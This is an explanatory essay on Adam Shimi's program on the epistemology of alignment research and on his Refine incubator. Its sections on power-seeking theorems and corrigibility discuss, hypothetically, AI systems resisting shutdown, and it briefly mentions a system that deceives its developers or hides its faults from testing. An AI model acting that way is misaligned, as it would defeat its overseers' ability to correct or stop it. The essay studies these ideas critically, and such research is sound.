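# Adam Shimi's "weird epistemologies of alignment" program and how it fared

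## What did Shimi's 2021 essay claim about how alignment research produces knowledge?

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. The field began before anyone had built a system capable enough to pose the problem in its most serious form, so its researchers have had to argue about machines they could not examine. In October 2021 Adam Shimi published *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, an essay on how such arguments can produce knowledge. Its subtitle, "The Weird Epistemologies of Alignment", refers to epistemology, the study of knowledge and how people acquire it. Shimi meant the essay partly as a research agenda, which he pursued first alone and then with a team at Conjecture, a London AI company.

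Shimi studied engineering in Toulouse and wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of distributed computing, which concerns what separate computers can achieve together by exchanging messages. By 2021 Shimi was an independent alignment researcher. The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post work and comment on each other's. Much of the writing there is conceptual alignment research, which proceeds mainly through arguments, definitions and theory rather than experiments on current models. Newcomers and machine-learning researchers often found this research baffling, and Shimi thought this was because nobody had spelled out its methods.

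### The disease that has not appeared yet

Shimi opens with a thought experiment in which you have to cure a disease that does not exist yet. With no patients, you cannot collect data or test drugs. In 2021, Shimi saw alignment as being in the same position, because neither the problem nor the technology that would cause it had appeared yet.

Shimi calls a way of producing knowledge an *epistemic strategy*. The main strategy of science is to model something, predict what it will do, and test the prediction. The test can be very indirect. Astronomers, for example, study black holes through the light from matter falling into them and the gravitational waves from their mergers. Engineers who do not yet know how to solve a problem can instead build the best thing they can think of, watch it fail, fix it and try again. Both strategies require access to the object, or at least its traces. Researchers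 can learn about a present-day language model by experimenting on it, but applying the results to a much more capable future system requires analogy or extrapolation, which no experiment available today can check. Trial and error has a further weakness, since researchers might get only one try with a sufficiently dangerous system.

Shimi draws three conclusions from this. The strategies of science and engineering do not outrank all others in alignment. Researchers should use every strategy they can find, because knowledge is so hard to ground. They should also make each strategy explicit and examine it, including those they borrow from science.

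Shimi makes clear that the first claim does not dismiss experiments. An earlier draft concluded that science and engineering could do nothing for alignment, but Shimi rejects that conclusion in the published version. Shimi compares the methods of science and engineering to tools so good that people normally get the right result without thinking about how the tools work. In alignment the same tools still work, but only for someone who does think about how they work. Shimi also denies that machine-learning research is useless for alignment. Shimi criticizes researchers who assume that a study must bear on alignment because its method is respectable, and who may end up making AI more capable without making it any safer.

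Shimi attributes several of the field's problems to researchers not stating their strategies. Some critics reject conceptual work merely because it lacks formalism or experiments, and others reject experimental work merely because it uses current technology. Researchers who rely on different strategies struggle to give each other useful feedback. Students learn the vocabulary and some of the concepts but, in Shimi's experience, have trouble contributing or criticising. Shimi offers no survey or case history for these claims, so they rest on the account of one well-placed participant.

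The rest of the essay is a demonstration in which Shimi compares each of several well-known alignment arguments with a result from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and memory they need. Shimi writes that people in that field are unusually good at extracting knowledge from unpromising places, including their own failures. Each comparison is meant to clarify the kind of alignment argument involved and where it could fail.

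### Convergent subgoals and smoothed analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these subgoals help with many different final goals. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an AI system could resist being switched off simply because it cannot finish its task while off.

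In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned a version of the thesis into theorems. They use the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour a given action, so they don't have to guess which reward function a future agent will have.

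As a small example of the counting, suppose an agent will end up in one of three states and stay there. Switching off leads to Off, while staying on lets it reach A or B. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are six possible arrangements.

| Reward in Off | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
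| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |

In four of the six, the best state requires staying on. This holds for any distinct numbers. If staying on makes 99 states available, the share rises to 99 in 100.

The table also shows the idea of the proof. Swapping the rewards of Off and A turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Every arrangement that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the last two rows are extra arrangements that favour staying on. In general, if the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of every future open after another, and no other action leads to any of them, then at least as many arrangements favour the first action over the second as the reverse. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that maximise long-run average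 reward, and conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state with no exit.

"Power" in the title has an exact meaning, namely the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of a state from which the agent can settle in either A or B is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

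So the count describes the range of possible goals, but it does not give the probability that an actual system will have a goal of one kind or the other. Four in six would be that probability only if all six arrangements were equally likely, and designers do not choose goals at random. If they made Off the best state nine times out of ten, the agent would stay on only one time in ten, even though the table would be the same.

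Shimi acknowledges this limit and explains what the theorems are good for by comparing them to smoothed analysis. The simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, runs fast in practice, but its running time grows exponentially on the worst inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the mismatch by adding a little random noise to each input and averaging the running time. Bad inputs are like steep, thin peaks on a flat plain, where a small nudge is enough to fall off. For Shimi, goals that do not reward power-seeking are also like these peaks, except that people want to land on them. The theorems describe this landscape and suggest that landing on such a peak is hard.

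A critic can draw two objections from this comparison. People may choose goals by a method that aims at the peaks, or they may choose from a smaller space of goals in which the peaks are broader, for instance if only small rearrangements of a goal are allowed. The second objection is stronger than Shimi's brief mention conveys. If a goal ranks 100 end states with Off first, Off stays first in only 1 of every 100 possible rearrangements, but in 98 of the 99 that swap two adjacent states in the ranking. Spielman and Teng's noise is small and local, whereas a rearrangement in the theorems can reverse a goal's whole ranking, so the analogy is weakest where it has to support a conclusion about difficulty.

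Turner and colleagues had seen the sampling problem themselves. They conceded in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others, and added in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. They also cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner later addressed realistic goals directly, noting that designers reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, and that most shufflings of such a reward are arbitrary assignments no one would write down. At that stage Turner still expected the results to hold in the appropriate cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, dropped the assumption of optimality because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and considered a range of other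 ways of making decisions.

By March 2024 Turner's view was much harsher. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) regrets having misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and lists both papers under "irrelevant counting arguments". First, even if most possible models have some property, training may not produce a model that has it. Turner repeats other critics' example of a neural network learning four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 cases gets the remaining ones wrong, yet trained networks do generalise to sums they have not seen. Second, current training methods use reward to control how strongly each example changes the network. Nothing guarantees that the finished network will have reward as its goal, so theorems about policies that are optimal for a reward function may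 describe a kind of agent that training does not produce.

Shimi's essay had identified the first weakness, since training is another procedure for sampling goals and may favour a small, unrepresentative part of the space. It had missed the second because, in both lines of attack, Shimi assumes that the system has a goal and optimises it, and questions only how the goal was picked. Turner does not infer that alignment is easy, and still worries about people who deliberately build autonomous agents and set them large tasks.

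The philosopher Thorstad (2026) presses the counting objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of things this person could do, the great majority of rearranged values favour a crime, but the person is no likelier to commit one. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. In the example above, with eight such states and still only A and B outside, eight arrangements in ten would favour going in. Either adding these states is a remarkably easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all eight as more or less the same. The second answer is far more plausible, and if it is right, the number of states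 is a poor guide to behaviour.

### Goodhart's law and the orthogonality thesis

Goodhart's law, as alignment researchers use it, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for when it is optimised hard. Shimi's example is a runner who only puts on running shoes to go running. Putting on the shoes is a very good proxy for running until the runner tries to do it as often as possible and spends the day tying and untying laces. In alignment, the law supports the view that small errors in specifying what people want can have large effects. A common objection is that the law assumes a fixed true objective, whereas what people want changes over the years.

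Computer scientists' standard way of handling this kind of worry is reduction. An easier problem *reduces* to a harder one if any solution to the harder problem would also yield a solution to the easier one. A proof that the easier problem is impossible then covers both, just as someone who cannot run five kilometres cannot run a marathon. If fixed values are easier to target than changing ones, any difficulty that Goodhart's law reveals for fixed values also applies to changing values, and nobody has to settle whether true values exist.

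Shimi leaves open whether the moving target is harder, and says the debate should be about that. There is some reason to doubt that it is. A method that handles every possible moving target must also handle one that stands still, so in the worst case the difficulty carries over. But a particular moving target may be easier to hit, for example if people's tastes drift towards whatever a system gives them (which might count as a different kind of failure). Goodhart's law is also a generalisation from cases, not an impossibility proof, so a reduction carries over only as much difficulty as the fixed case has.

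Shimi's last comparison is between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the barriers around P versus NP. The thesis holds that a system's competence and its goals are largely independent. It is usually used to answer people who expect alignment by default because a very capable AI would understand what its makers meant. Such an AI could understand this without caring about it. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The question was still open after decades of work when Shimi wrote, but complexity theorists had proved that three families of techniques cannot settle it by themselves. A new proof attempt therefore has to get around all three, and a reader can check for that first. In the same way, a reader can reject an argument for alignment by default if it appeals to competence alone.

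Counterexamples to the literal orthogonality thesis therefore do little to weaken it as a check. Bostrom grants that some goals require a minimum of competence, but to defeat the check, a critic would have to show that competence by itself leads to good goals. Unlike the barriers in complexity theory, which are theorems, the thesis rests on argument, so it can shift the burden of proof but can't settle the question. It also rules out fewer optimistic arguments than one might expect. Thorstad expects an intelligent system to prefer shutting itself down to disempowering humanity, based on both its capacity to learn values and reasonably well-chosen training. Shimi's check doesn't rule out an argument of that form, which has to be assessed on what training actually does.

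### Objections in the comments

Comments on *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* questioned its starting point more than its analogies. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, wondered how different alignment was from ordinary science. He noted that neuroscientists have brains to study, but are often unsure which experiments matter and borrow ideas from philosophy, simple models and even aesthetic preference. They too argue about whether their results say anything about how the brain works. Shimi agreed that nearly every discipline uses more strategies than "model, predict, test", but maintained that alignment differs because its object of study does not exist and the problem may be urgent. Shimi suggested that a closer parallel would be trying to cure a human neurological disease with access only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage.

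The reply works, but it means accepting that mixed and informal methods are normal, which makes alignment less weird than the subtitle suggests. The remaining difference is that a neuroscientist can eventually go back to a human brain and check. How much this matters depends on how closely today's AI resembles the systems people worry about, and Shimi assumed the resemblance was distant. Another commenter, who had worked on the early universe during a doctorate, gave an example that fits Shimi's diagnosis rather well. Cosmologists in that field cannot experiment or observe directly either. As far as this commenter had seen, everyone relied on personal intuition, and people who disagreed spectacularly made little attempt to find out why.

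Shai also suggested pure mathematics as a better source of strategies than theoretical computer science. Shimi answered that pure mathematicians study abstractions for their own sake, whereas computer scientists need theirs to fit a real phenomenon, computation. That is a fair reason to look to computer science first, but it doesn't justify leaving mathematics out, since Shimi wanted every available strategy.

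The longest exchange was with Koen Holtman, who wrote the 2019 paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off). Holtman objected that the essay had left out the main strategy of modern engineering. Engineers design bridges by calculating with applied mathematics and materials science rather than by tinkering, and they deliberately build things they can analyse. Holtman thought alignment researchers too often discussed advanced AI as though it had evolved and they had found it in the wild. Holtman's remedy was formal methods, which use mathematics to specify what a system must do and to prove that a design does it.

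Shimi called the point about engineering fair, but replied that this kind of calculation needs a mature science, and that people built bridges for thousands of years without one. Shimi, who had done a doctorate in a formal-methods laboratory, criticized formal methods as slow, saying that it took two years to verify CompCert, a compiler for most of the C programming language. They also require a specification, and Shimi thought writing one for alignment would be about as hard as proving that P and NP differ. Developers who did not believe in catastrophic errors would see no reason to accept the delay. Shimi expected deep learning to reach dangerous systems in 15 to 30 years, and formal methods to reach them in perhaps a century or two.

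Holtman answered that this described checking finished code. Holtman meant instead writing the proof and the program together, and using mathematics to clarify a design before any code exists. Holtman also argued that no one needed to specify all of human morality, because one could define a single useful safety property, such as not resisting the off switch, and prove that an agent has it whatever learning algorithm it contains. Shimi doubted that anyone could usefully specify even such limited properties, and asked for examples. Holtman replied with an annotated list of more than a dozen papers, including a 2015 paper on corrigibility from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later work on agents that people can safely interrupt. The exchange ends without a reply from Shimi.

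Shimi's case holds against the plan of verifying a large trained network against a complete statement of what people want, because no such statement exists. It is much weaker against Holtman's narrower plan. The list shows that researchers can state particular safety properties precisely, which Shimi had asked to see, but not that the properties will hold in practice. By Holtman's own account, the 2015 authors failed to design an agent with the properties they had defined. A proof that abstracts away from the learning algorithm applies to a real system only if that system behaves like the agent in the proof. Turner later found the same gap between the power-seeking theorems and trained networks. Shimi could have treated formal design as one more epistemic strategy and asked at which step it might fail, as the essay does for three other arguments. Instead, Shimi wrote of "the complete irrelevance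 of formal methods for alignment", which is odd because Shimi had just urged the field to use every strategy it could find.

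## How did Shimi turn the essay into a research program, and did it help researchers?

Within weeks of the essay, Shimi began applying its advice to other people's work. In each *epistemic analysis*, Shimi listed the steps by which a piece of research was supposed to produce knowledge and asked how each step could fail. Shimi hoped the analyses would show newcomers what the research was for, direct critics to the steps that mattered, and gradually give the field a cookbook of strategies.

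### Taking selection theorems apart

The fullest of these analyses covers a program by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth asks what kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit, will produce across a broad class of environments. Some such theorems already exist. Suppose, for example, that an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes $1.20 and pays back $1, whatever the weather. An agent that buys and sells at its stated prices is safe from such sets of bets, called Dutch books, only if the two prices add up to exactly a dollar.

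Shimi divides a selection theorem into three parts. In this example, the selection is the rule that exploitable agents lose out. The environments must include a bookmaker who offers both tickets, since otherwise the agent never loses money from its mistake. The constraint on the agent is that its prices add up. Shimi points out that a broader class of environments makes the theorem easier to prove, because it contains more situations in which a bad agent loses out, but harder to apply, because the real world has to contain all those situations too.

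Selection can be a mechanism, meaning a process such as natural selection, or only a criterion, such as "no bookmaker can exploit it". Existing theorems mostly use criteria, because mathematicians tend to work backwards from the behaviour they want to derive. They risk writing the conclusion into the criterion, and anyone who applies such a theorem still has to explain why something in the world would enforce the criterion.

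Existing theorems also give only *behavioural* constraints, on what an agent must do or be able to do. Wentworth wanted *structural* ones, on what is inside it, such as a separate model of the world that connects to the rest of the agent in a known way. Shimi thought structural results would restore part of what alignment lacks, since researchers would know something about how a future system works before anyone had built it. But these results can only be probabilistic, showing that most selected agents have the structure, because a selection process may always happen to produce a makeshift agent that does well without it. Wentworth suggested that training and evolution more easily find and keep solutions that still work after small changes, and that these may mostly be modular.

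For each way of arguing this, Shimi listed ways to break the argument:

| Claim | How a critic can break it |
|---|---|
| Agents with the structure are easier to find | Show that the selection process easily finds many agents without it |
| Most selected agents have the structure | Show that they are not a majority, or that the proof considers the wrong set of agents |
| A sample of agents usually has the structure | Show that the sampling method and the real process favour different agents |
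| The mechanism in the theorem matches the real one | Show that the real one differs in ways that greatly change what it selects |

The objection about sampling is close to the one Turner made in 2024 against counting arguments for power-seeking, so the list had already included a real weakness in this kind of work.

However, the list doesn't explain how to apply a theorem to the real world. Suppose someone has proved that selected agents must bet consistently and wants to apply this to a trained language model. They have to decide what counts as a bet, and what the model would have to do to violate the theorem. Shimi believed that most applications of theorems go wrong at this step, and had personally done it but could not describe how to do it well, so Shimi left it as an open problem. This considerably limits the value of the analysis, because mathematicians already know how to check a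 proof but have no agreed procedure for interpreting a theorem in this way.

Wentworth, who had commented on a draft, responded warmly and called Shimi's explanation of why structural theorems would help possibly the best one-sentence summary of the point. Wentworth also read the list of ways to break the theorems as a list of possible experiments, and concluded that selection theorems could open up a lot of empirical work on agency. This response is good evidence that the analysis was accurate and that Wentworth found it useful, but weaker evidence that Wentworth did anything differently afterward.

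Shimi went further with an argument by Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, and repaired it. Byrnes had argued that every alignment proposal involves trade-offs between safety and capability. He gave examples such as testing, which makes a system safer but takes time and money, but examples alone cannot show that a trade-off is unavoidable. Shimi borrowed a technique from impossibility proofs and asked what a proposal without such a trade-off would look like. There were two possibilities. In the first, further testing would be useless because the system could hide its faults, and people would still disagree over whether to release it. In the second, even the most cautious researchers would have to be certain that the proposal worked, which Shimi thought wildly improbable.

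By early 2022 Shimi felt trapped, because many problems might be solved with better epistemic tools, but working on those problems left no time to develop the tools. So Shimi set aside two months of research time to read about subjects from philosophy of science to the principles of animation, and planned to publish several posts a week. One aim was to learn how to design experiments on current models that would provide evidence about much more advanced ones. The resulting series, *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, has seven posts including its introduction, although even two a week would have produced about seventeen. One reader was mildly sceptical of the move away from concrete problems, and cited a remark attributed to Richard Feynman that philosophy of science is about as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds.

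### Six assumptions

Shimi took these interests to Conjecture, which started work in March 2022. In *No One Size Fit All Epistemic Strategy*, Shimi argued that physicists have succeeded partly because their problems are easy, and described the job at Conjecture as finding the right epistemic strategy for each circumstance. That job requires an account of what makes alignment's circumstances hard. Shimi (2022) gave one that June in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing.

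The phrase "epistemological vigilance" in the title comes from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, by way of the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron. It means the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's methods. For instance, a sociologist who surveys a random sample of people loses the detail of who knows whom, so the survey will mislead if the thing under study depends on that detail.

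*Direct access* is the assumption that researchers can experiment on the phenomenon itself. Shimi had already ruled this out for alignment in the 2021 essay. Researchers could wait until the dangerous systems exist, but this depends on *iteration*, the assumption that one can safely try, fail and try again. Shimi had been struck by how much broke during the Apollo program, and how the engineers reached the Moon by testing everything and fixing it until it worked. If researchers get no second attempt with a powerful AI system, they must do the work before they have access to it.

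How bad a first failure could be depends in turn on *boundedness*, the assumption that the quantities in a problem stay within limits one can estimate. Bridge builders know roughly what loads to expect. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has limited computing time, and today's methods would fail against an attacker without that limit. Shimi knew of no limit, other than the laws of physics, on how strongly a future AI system could reshape the world. Shimi would accept a solution that works without a limit, evidence for a limit low enough to help, or a way to enforce one, but not a limit assumed only to make a proof work.

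The other three assumptions concern prediction. *Relaxed ergodicity* means that one can estimate a system's future behaviour, on almost every path it might take, by averaging over what it might do now. This works for many properties of a gas in a box, but it fails when something is steering the system. Someone who had watched a deck of cards through a thousand shuffles would not expect to see it in perfect order, but a person can sort it in a few minutes. Shimi expects powerful optimisation, the steering of the world towards particular outcomes, to make improbable states probable in the same way.

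*Closedness* is the assumption that one can study a phenomenon on its own or in a simplified setting. It can fail in computer security, where an attacker can sometimes extract a secret by measuring how much power a processor draws, which the formal model of the system leaves out. The *Newtonian* assumption is that a system responds to interventions in a straightforward way, as a ball responds to a push. Tumours often don't respond this way, because a cancer may adapt to a drug that blocks some of its signalling pathways by relying on the rest. Similarly, correcting an AI system that deceives its developers might change how it pursues its aim without changing the aim. A system that exploits overlooked details or gets round interventions has more ways of reaching improbable states, so both failures also undermine relaxed ergodicity.

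Shimi asked readers only to stop relying on the six assumptions without realizing it, not to agree that all six fail. In an appendix, Shimi gave Conjecture's firmer position that each assumption would break by default. Shimi also acknowledged in a footnote that most of the content came from earlier writers such as Bostrom, and that the contribution was to state the assumptions and bring them together.

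The six assumptions are less independent than they look, however, because Shimi's reasons for doubting them all appeal to very strong optimisation. Anyone who doubts that future AI systems will steer the world so forcefully can question all six reasons at once, and Shimi does not defend that premise at length. One reader of *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* did question it, observing that engineers have already optimised the world a great deal and that a superintelligence might not be able to do much more. Another replied that it would be enough for an AI system to work out in a year or two what people would need a century to discover and defend against. Shimi had hoped the list would help people find the exact point on which they disagreed, and it seems to have done so in this exchange.

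Readers had more trouble with the Newtonian assumption. Robert Kirk asked whether Shimi meant that complex systems are hard to predict, or that a strong optimiser will find another path if one is blocked. Shimi described it as the assumption that one can predict an intervention's result without understanding the internal mechanism in detail. This answer covers both of Kirk's cases, although they call for different responses. A better model may be enough to predict a complex system, but blocking one path after another may be futile against an optimiser, however well one models it.

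More than two dozen later posts and comments link to the piece, at least ten of them from Conjecture itself. We can't tell from the links whether the people who wrote those posts and comments worked any differently afterwards.

### Methodological therapy

By September 2022, Conjecture had an epistemology team of three: Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) admitted for the team that "we have failed until now to make our theory of impact legible", both to themselves and to outside reviewers. They had not explained how understanding knowledge better would speed up alignment research within the 5 to 15 years they thought relevant.

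To find out what researchers needed, the team interviewed Wentworth, Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski, as well as colleagues at Conjecture and participants in Refine, the incubator Shimi was then running. Interviewees often described four activities as difficult and resource-intensive. Running experiments came up most, followed by formalising intuitions, unifying scattered insights into one framework, and proving theorems, though Shimi gives no counts.

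The team's reaction was that none of these is strictly necessary for producing knowledge, and Shimi offered a historical case for each:

- Einstein developed relativity without new experiments, by drawing on known physical laws.
- Michael Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalising them, through careful experiments and drawings of lines of force.
- The International Temperature Scale grounds thermometers without a unified account, by interpolating between 14 scales and ranges.
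- Complexity theorists gathered evidence that P and NP differ without a proof, by connecting the question to many other problems.

Researchers might therefore be wrong about what would help them, even if they were right about where their time went. Someone who finds experiments slow may need a cheaper alternative rather than faster experiments. Shimi blamed *cached methodologies*, habits about how research should proceed that people follow without noticing, such as the belief that one must prove a statement to learn whether it is true. The proposed therapy was to bring such habits to light in conversation and then revise them with help from the history of science. Six questions would guide it:

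- What is the researcher trying to accomplish?
- Which cached methodologies is the researcher following?
- How did past scientists and inventors achieve similar aims?
- Which methodologies have people used in the history of science and technology, what did these allow, and how did they fail?
- What purpose does the researcher's present methodology serve?
- How could exposing or replacing it do harm?

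Linda Linsefors, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics, objected that every historical example involves at least one of the four activities. Faraday had no formalism but experimented constantly. Complexity theorists connect P versus NP to other problems largely by proving theorems. Linsefors added that physicists divide the labour, so a theorist who does no experiments can still depend on other people's. If so, the examples could equally be evidence that the four activities matter.

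Shimi replied that the activities are often valuable, but that people go from this to thinking they must always do them. Linsefors accepted the clarification. Linsefors had taken the post to mean that researchers could do without all four activities at once, which the examples do not support, and had thought it too obvious to need saying that they can sometimes do without one. The weaker claim is true, but it gives a researcher little to act on. Knowing that Einstein succeeded without new experiments doesn't help someone studying neural networks decide which of their experiments to drop. They would also need to know what made the shortcut work and whether the same conditions hold in their case.

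Linsefors then asked why intelligent people would follow a cached methodology, and answered from experience. As a doctoral student, Linsefors had used a supervisor's method to get started quickly, and had spent less time on the field's assumptions than seemed right, partly because of the pressure to keep publishing. If this is typical, therapy addresses the wrong cause, because Linsefors had noticed the habit but lacked the time to question it, and talking about method would not have provided that time.

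Another commenter warned that the rest of a researcher's work adapts to their method, so replacing the method will usually cause some disruption. The commenter suggested experimenting on newcomers, who have less to lose. Shimi preferred established researchers because their earlier work provides a baseline for judging whether the therapy helps. Shimi also expected to start gently, by pointing out habits and showing alternatives, and to replace methods only much later.

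### Shortcuts and results

Four days before Shimi's plan appeared, a philosopher of science interested in AI safety published a more general doubt. This writer had been asking everyone how to speed up research, and the best answer was also the most trivial, which was to do more empirical work and to build and test more models. Useful insights into how science works are rare because seeing a pattern takes many historical cases, and because social causes are hard to separate from intellectual ones. Discoveries look obvious only in hindsight. The writer therefore thought that epistemology offered no shortcut to faster alignment research. Alignment might also seem stranger than it is, partly because researchers are looking at it from the inside.

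The writer recognised that the advice to do more empirical work is less helpful when the object of study does not exist yet. The argument also doesn't rule out small gains, such as saving one researcher from one pointless proof. Shimi expected such gains early, and thought that answering even one or two of the six questions would probably be useful. The team planned to test this by trying the therapy on Conjecture's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, and on the Refine participants, before extending it to others.

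No result of that trial seems to have been published. Conjecture's *Latest Articles*, which runs to February 2024, lists neither a report of it nor any of the three posts Shimi had promised "soon" on Faraday, thermometry and complexity theory.

On 23 November, two months after the plan, Conjecture published *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). In it, the company said its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months, when the trial should have taken place, than in its first six. Conjecture attributed the improvement to switching from long, deep projects to much faster cycles of work. It did not mention therapy, so there is no way to tell whether Shimi's team had any part in the improvement.

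Assessing the epistemology work as a whole, Conjecture gave the team full credit for taking on questions that few others were asking, and said the answers had clarified much of the company's own strategy. But it concluded that the work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". Conjecture judged most of its other research about as harshly, calling the practical use of its main interpretability result negligible and saying that experienced researchers had not found its popular essay on language models helpful. It judged all of this work by whether it made direct progress on alignment. Shimi's team had set out to make other researchers faster, and Conjecture offered no evidence on whether it had done so, beyond the help to the company's own planning.

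## What was Refine meant to do, and why did Shimi say its pilot failed?

With Refine, Shimi tried to bring in new people who would approach alignment in new ways, whereas Shimi's team designed methodological therapy for existing alignment researchers. Shimi invited applications in April 2022 and explained the reasoning that July in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Shimi thought none of the existing approaches was a full solution, though many might be *productive mistakes*, failed ideas that later researchers can build on. Shimi also argued from the history of science that many hard problems had been solved by a lot of people looking at them in different ways rather than by a lone genius. Shimi concluded that the field needed many more researchers working from different angles.

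This goes further than the 2021 essay, in which Shimi urged researchers to use every epistemic strategy they could find. One researcher can use several strategies, so the essay alone does not imply that newcomers need their own agendas. Shimi added the premise that the usual training made everyone think alike. Almost every route into conceptual research went through a mentor with an established agenda, and students absorbed the mentor's view of the problem before they could form their own.

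Shimi saw two other obstacles. Many people wrongly believed that a conceptual researcher had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Anyone who started alone also got almost no feedback, because researchers mostly got it by asking each other and newcomers didn't know any of them.

### Two weeks of teaching, ten of feedback

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France for administrative reasons and then at Conjecture's offices in London. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, funded it. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing.

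Shimi most wanted people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for those who keep trying new things until they solve a problem. Access to unusual ideas mattered second most, and an understanding of alignment mattered least. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Paul Bricman and Linda Linsefors, who criticised the methodological therapy plan that September. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

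Before Refine began, participants read posts by five researchers with different views of the alignment problem. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science, including epistemological vigilance, and a week on how alignment research produces knowledge. For the remaining ten weeks, each participant proposed ideas and discussed them with Shimi, who asked what an idea assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If there was no clear way to improve the idea, the participant wrote it up and started another. Otherwise, the participant used the next round to follow up on what the discussion had raised.

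Shimi was the only mentor, and deliberately offered help with almost any approach instead of supervising work on a favourite. In mid-September, according to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (Shimi, 2022), he was still pushing participants to generate and revise ideas, and planned to focus in October on making those ideas understandable to others. Five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

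### The score

Shimi published the verdict on 24 November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). The target had been to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", comparable to Wentworth or Kosoy. Shimi gave the outcomes without names:

- Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches.
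- One was still developing an idea.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of recruiting, training and supporting researchers.
- One felt the need for more training before working directly on alignment.

Measured against the target, Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5.

Shimi was nevertheless happy with much of the pilot. In an exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had become more productive, met many researchers and published around 25 forum posts. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Shimi expected most, if not all, of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

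This is weak evidence of what Refine achieved. The survey covers five people, who were answering the person who had chosen and mentored them, and they could only guess what they would have done without Refine. Some already worked in alignment, so their understanding at the end may partly predate the program. Shimi acknowledged this in a footnote, along with some negative feedback, but argued that praise is significant in such a critical field. That depends on how many researchers were asked and how many were unimpressed, which Shimi doesn't report. Shimi also doesn't report whether the five evaluators found the research exciting.

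The *Refine* list on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, has 19 posts by participants from August to early November. Bricman wrote eight, Chin seven, Gietelink Oldenziel three and Linsefors one. None are by Leake, though the list may be incomplete. Several are about learning or writing, including Chin's summary of a course on machine-learning safety and Gietelink Oldenziel's account of what had helped with writing more, so the total is a better measure of productivity than of new research directions.

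The day before, Conjecture had called Refine a better field-building effort than research effort, and reported that most participants had mainly valued being immersed in the field and understanding the hard parts of alignment better. Outside critics who reviewed the company in 2023 also thought Refine had missed its goals, but they relied on Shimi's account, so their judgement adds no independent evidence.

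### Shimi's diagnosis

Shimi blamed the result on not having focused enough on Refine's goal. The program had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a community centred on forums such as LessWrong, so the applicants were alike in many ways and there was no real chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. Selection had also been too loose for a program that expected independent research straight away. Shimi now wanted people who were eager to start work on conceptual alignment immediately, could bear the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, produced their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

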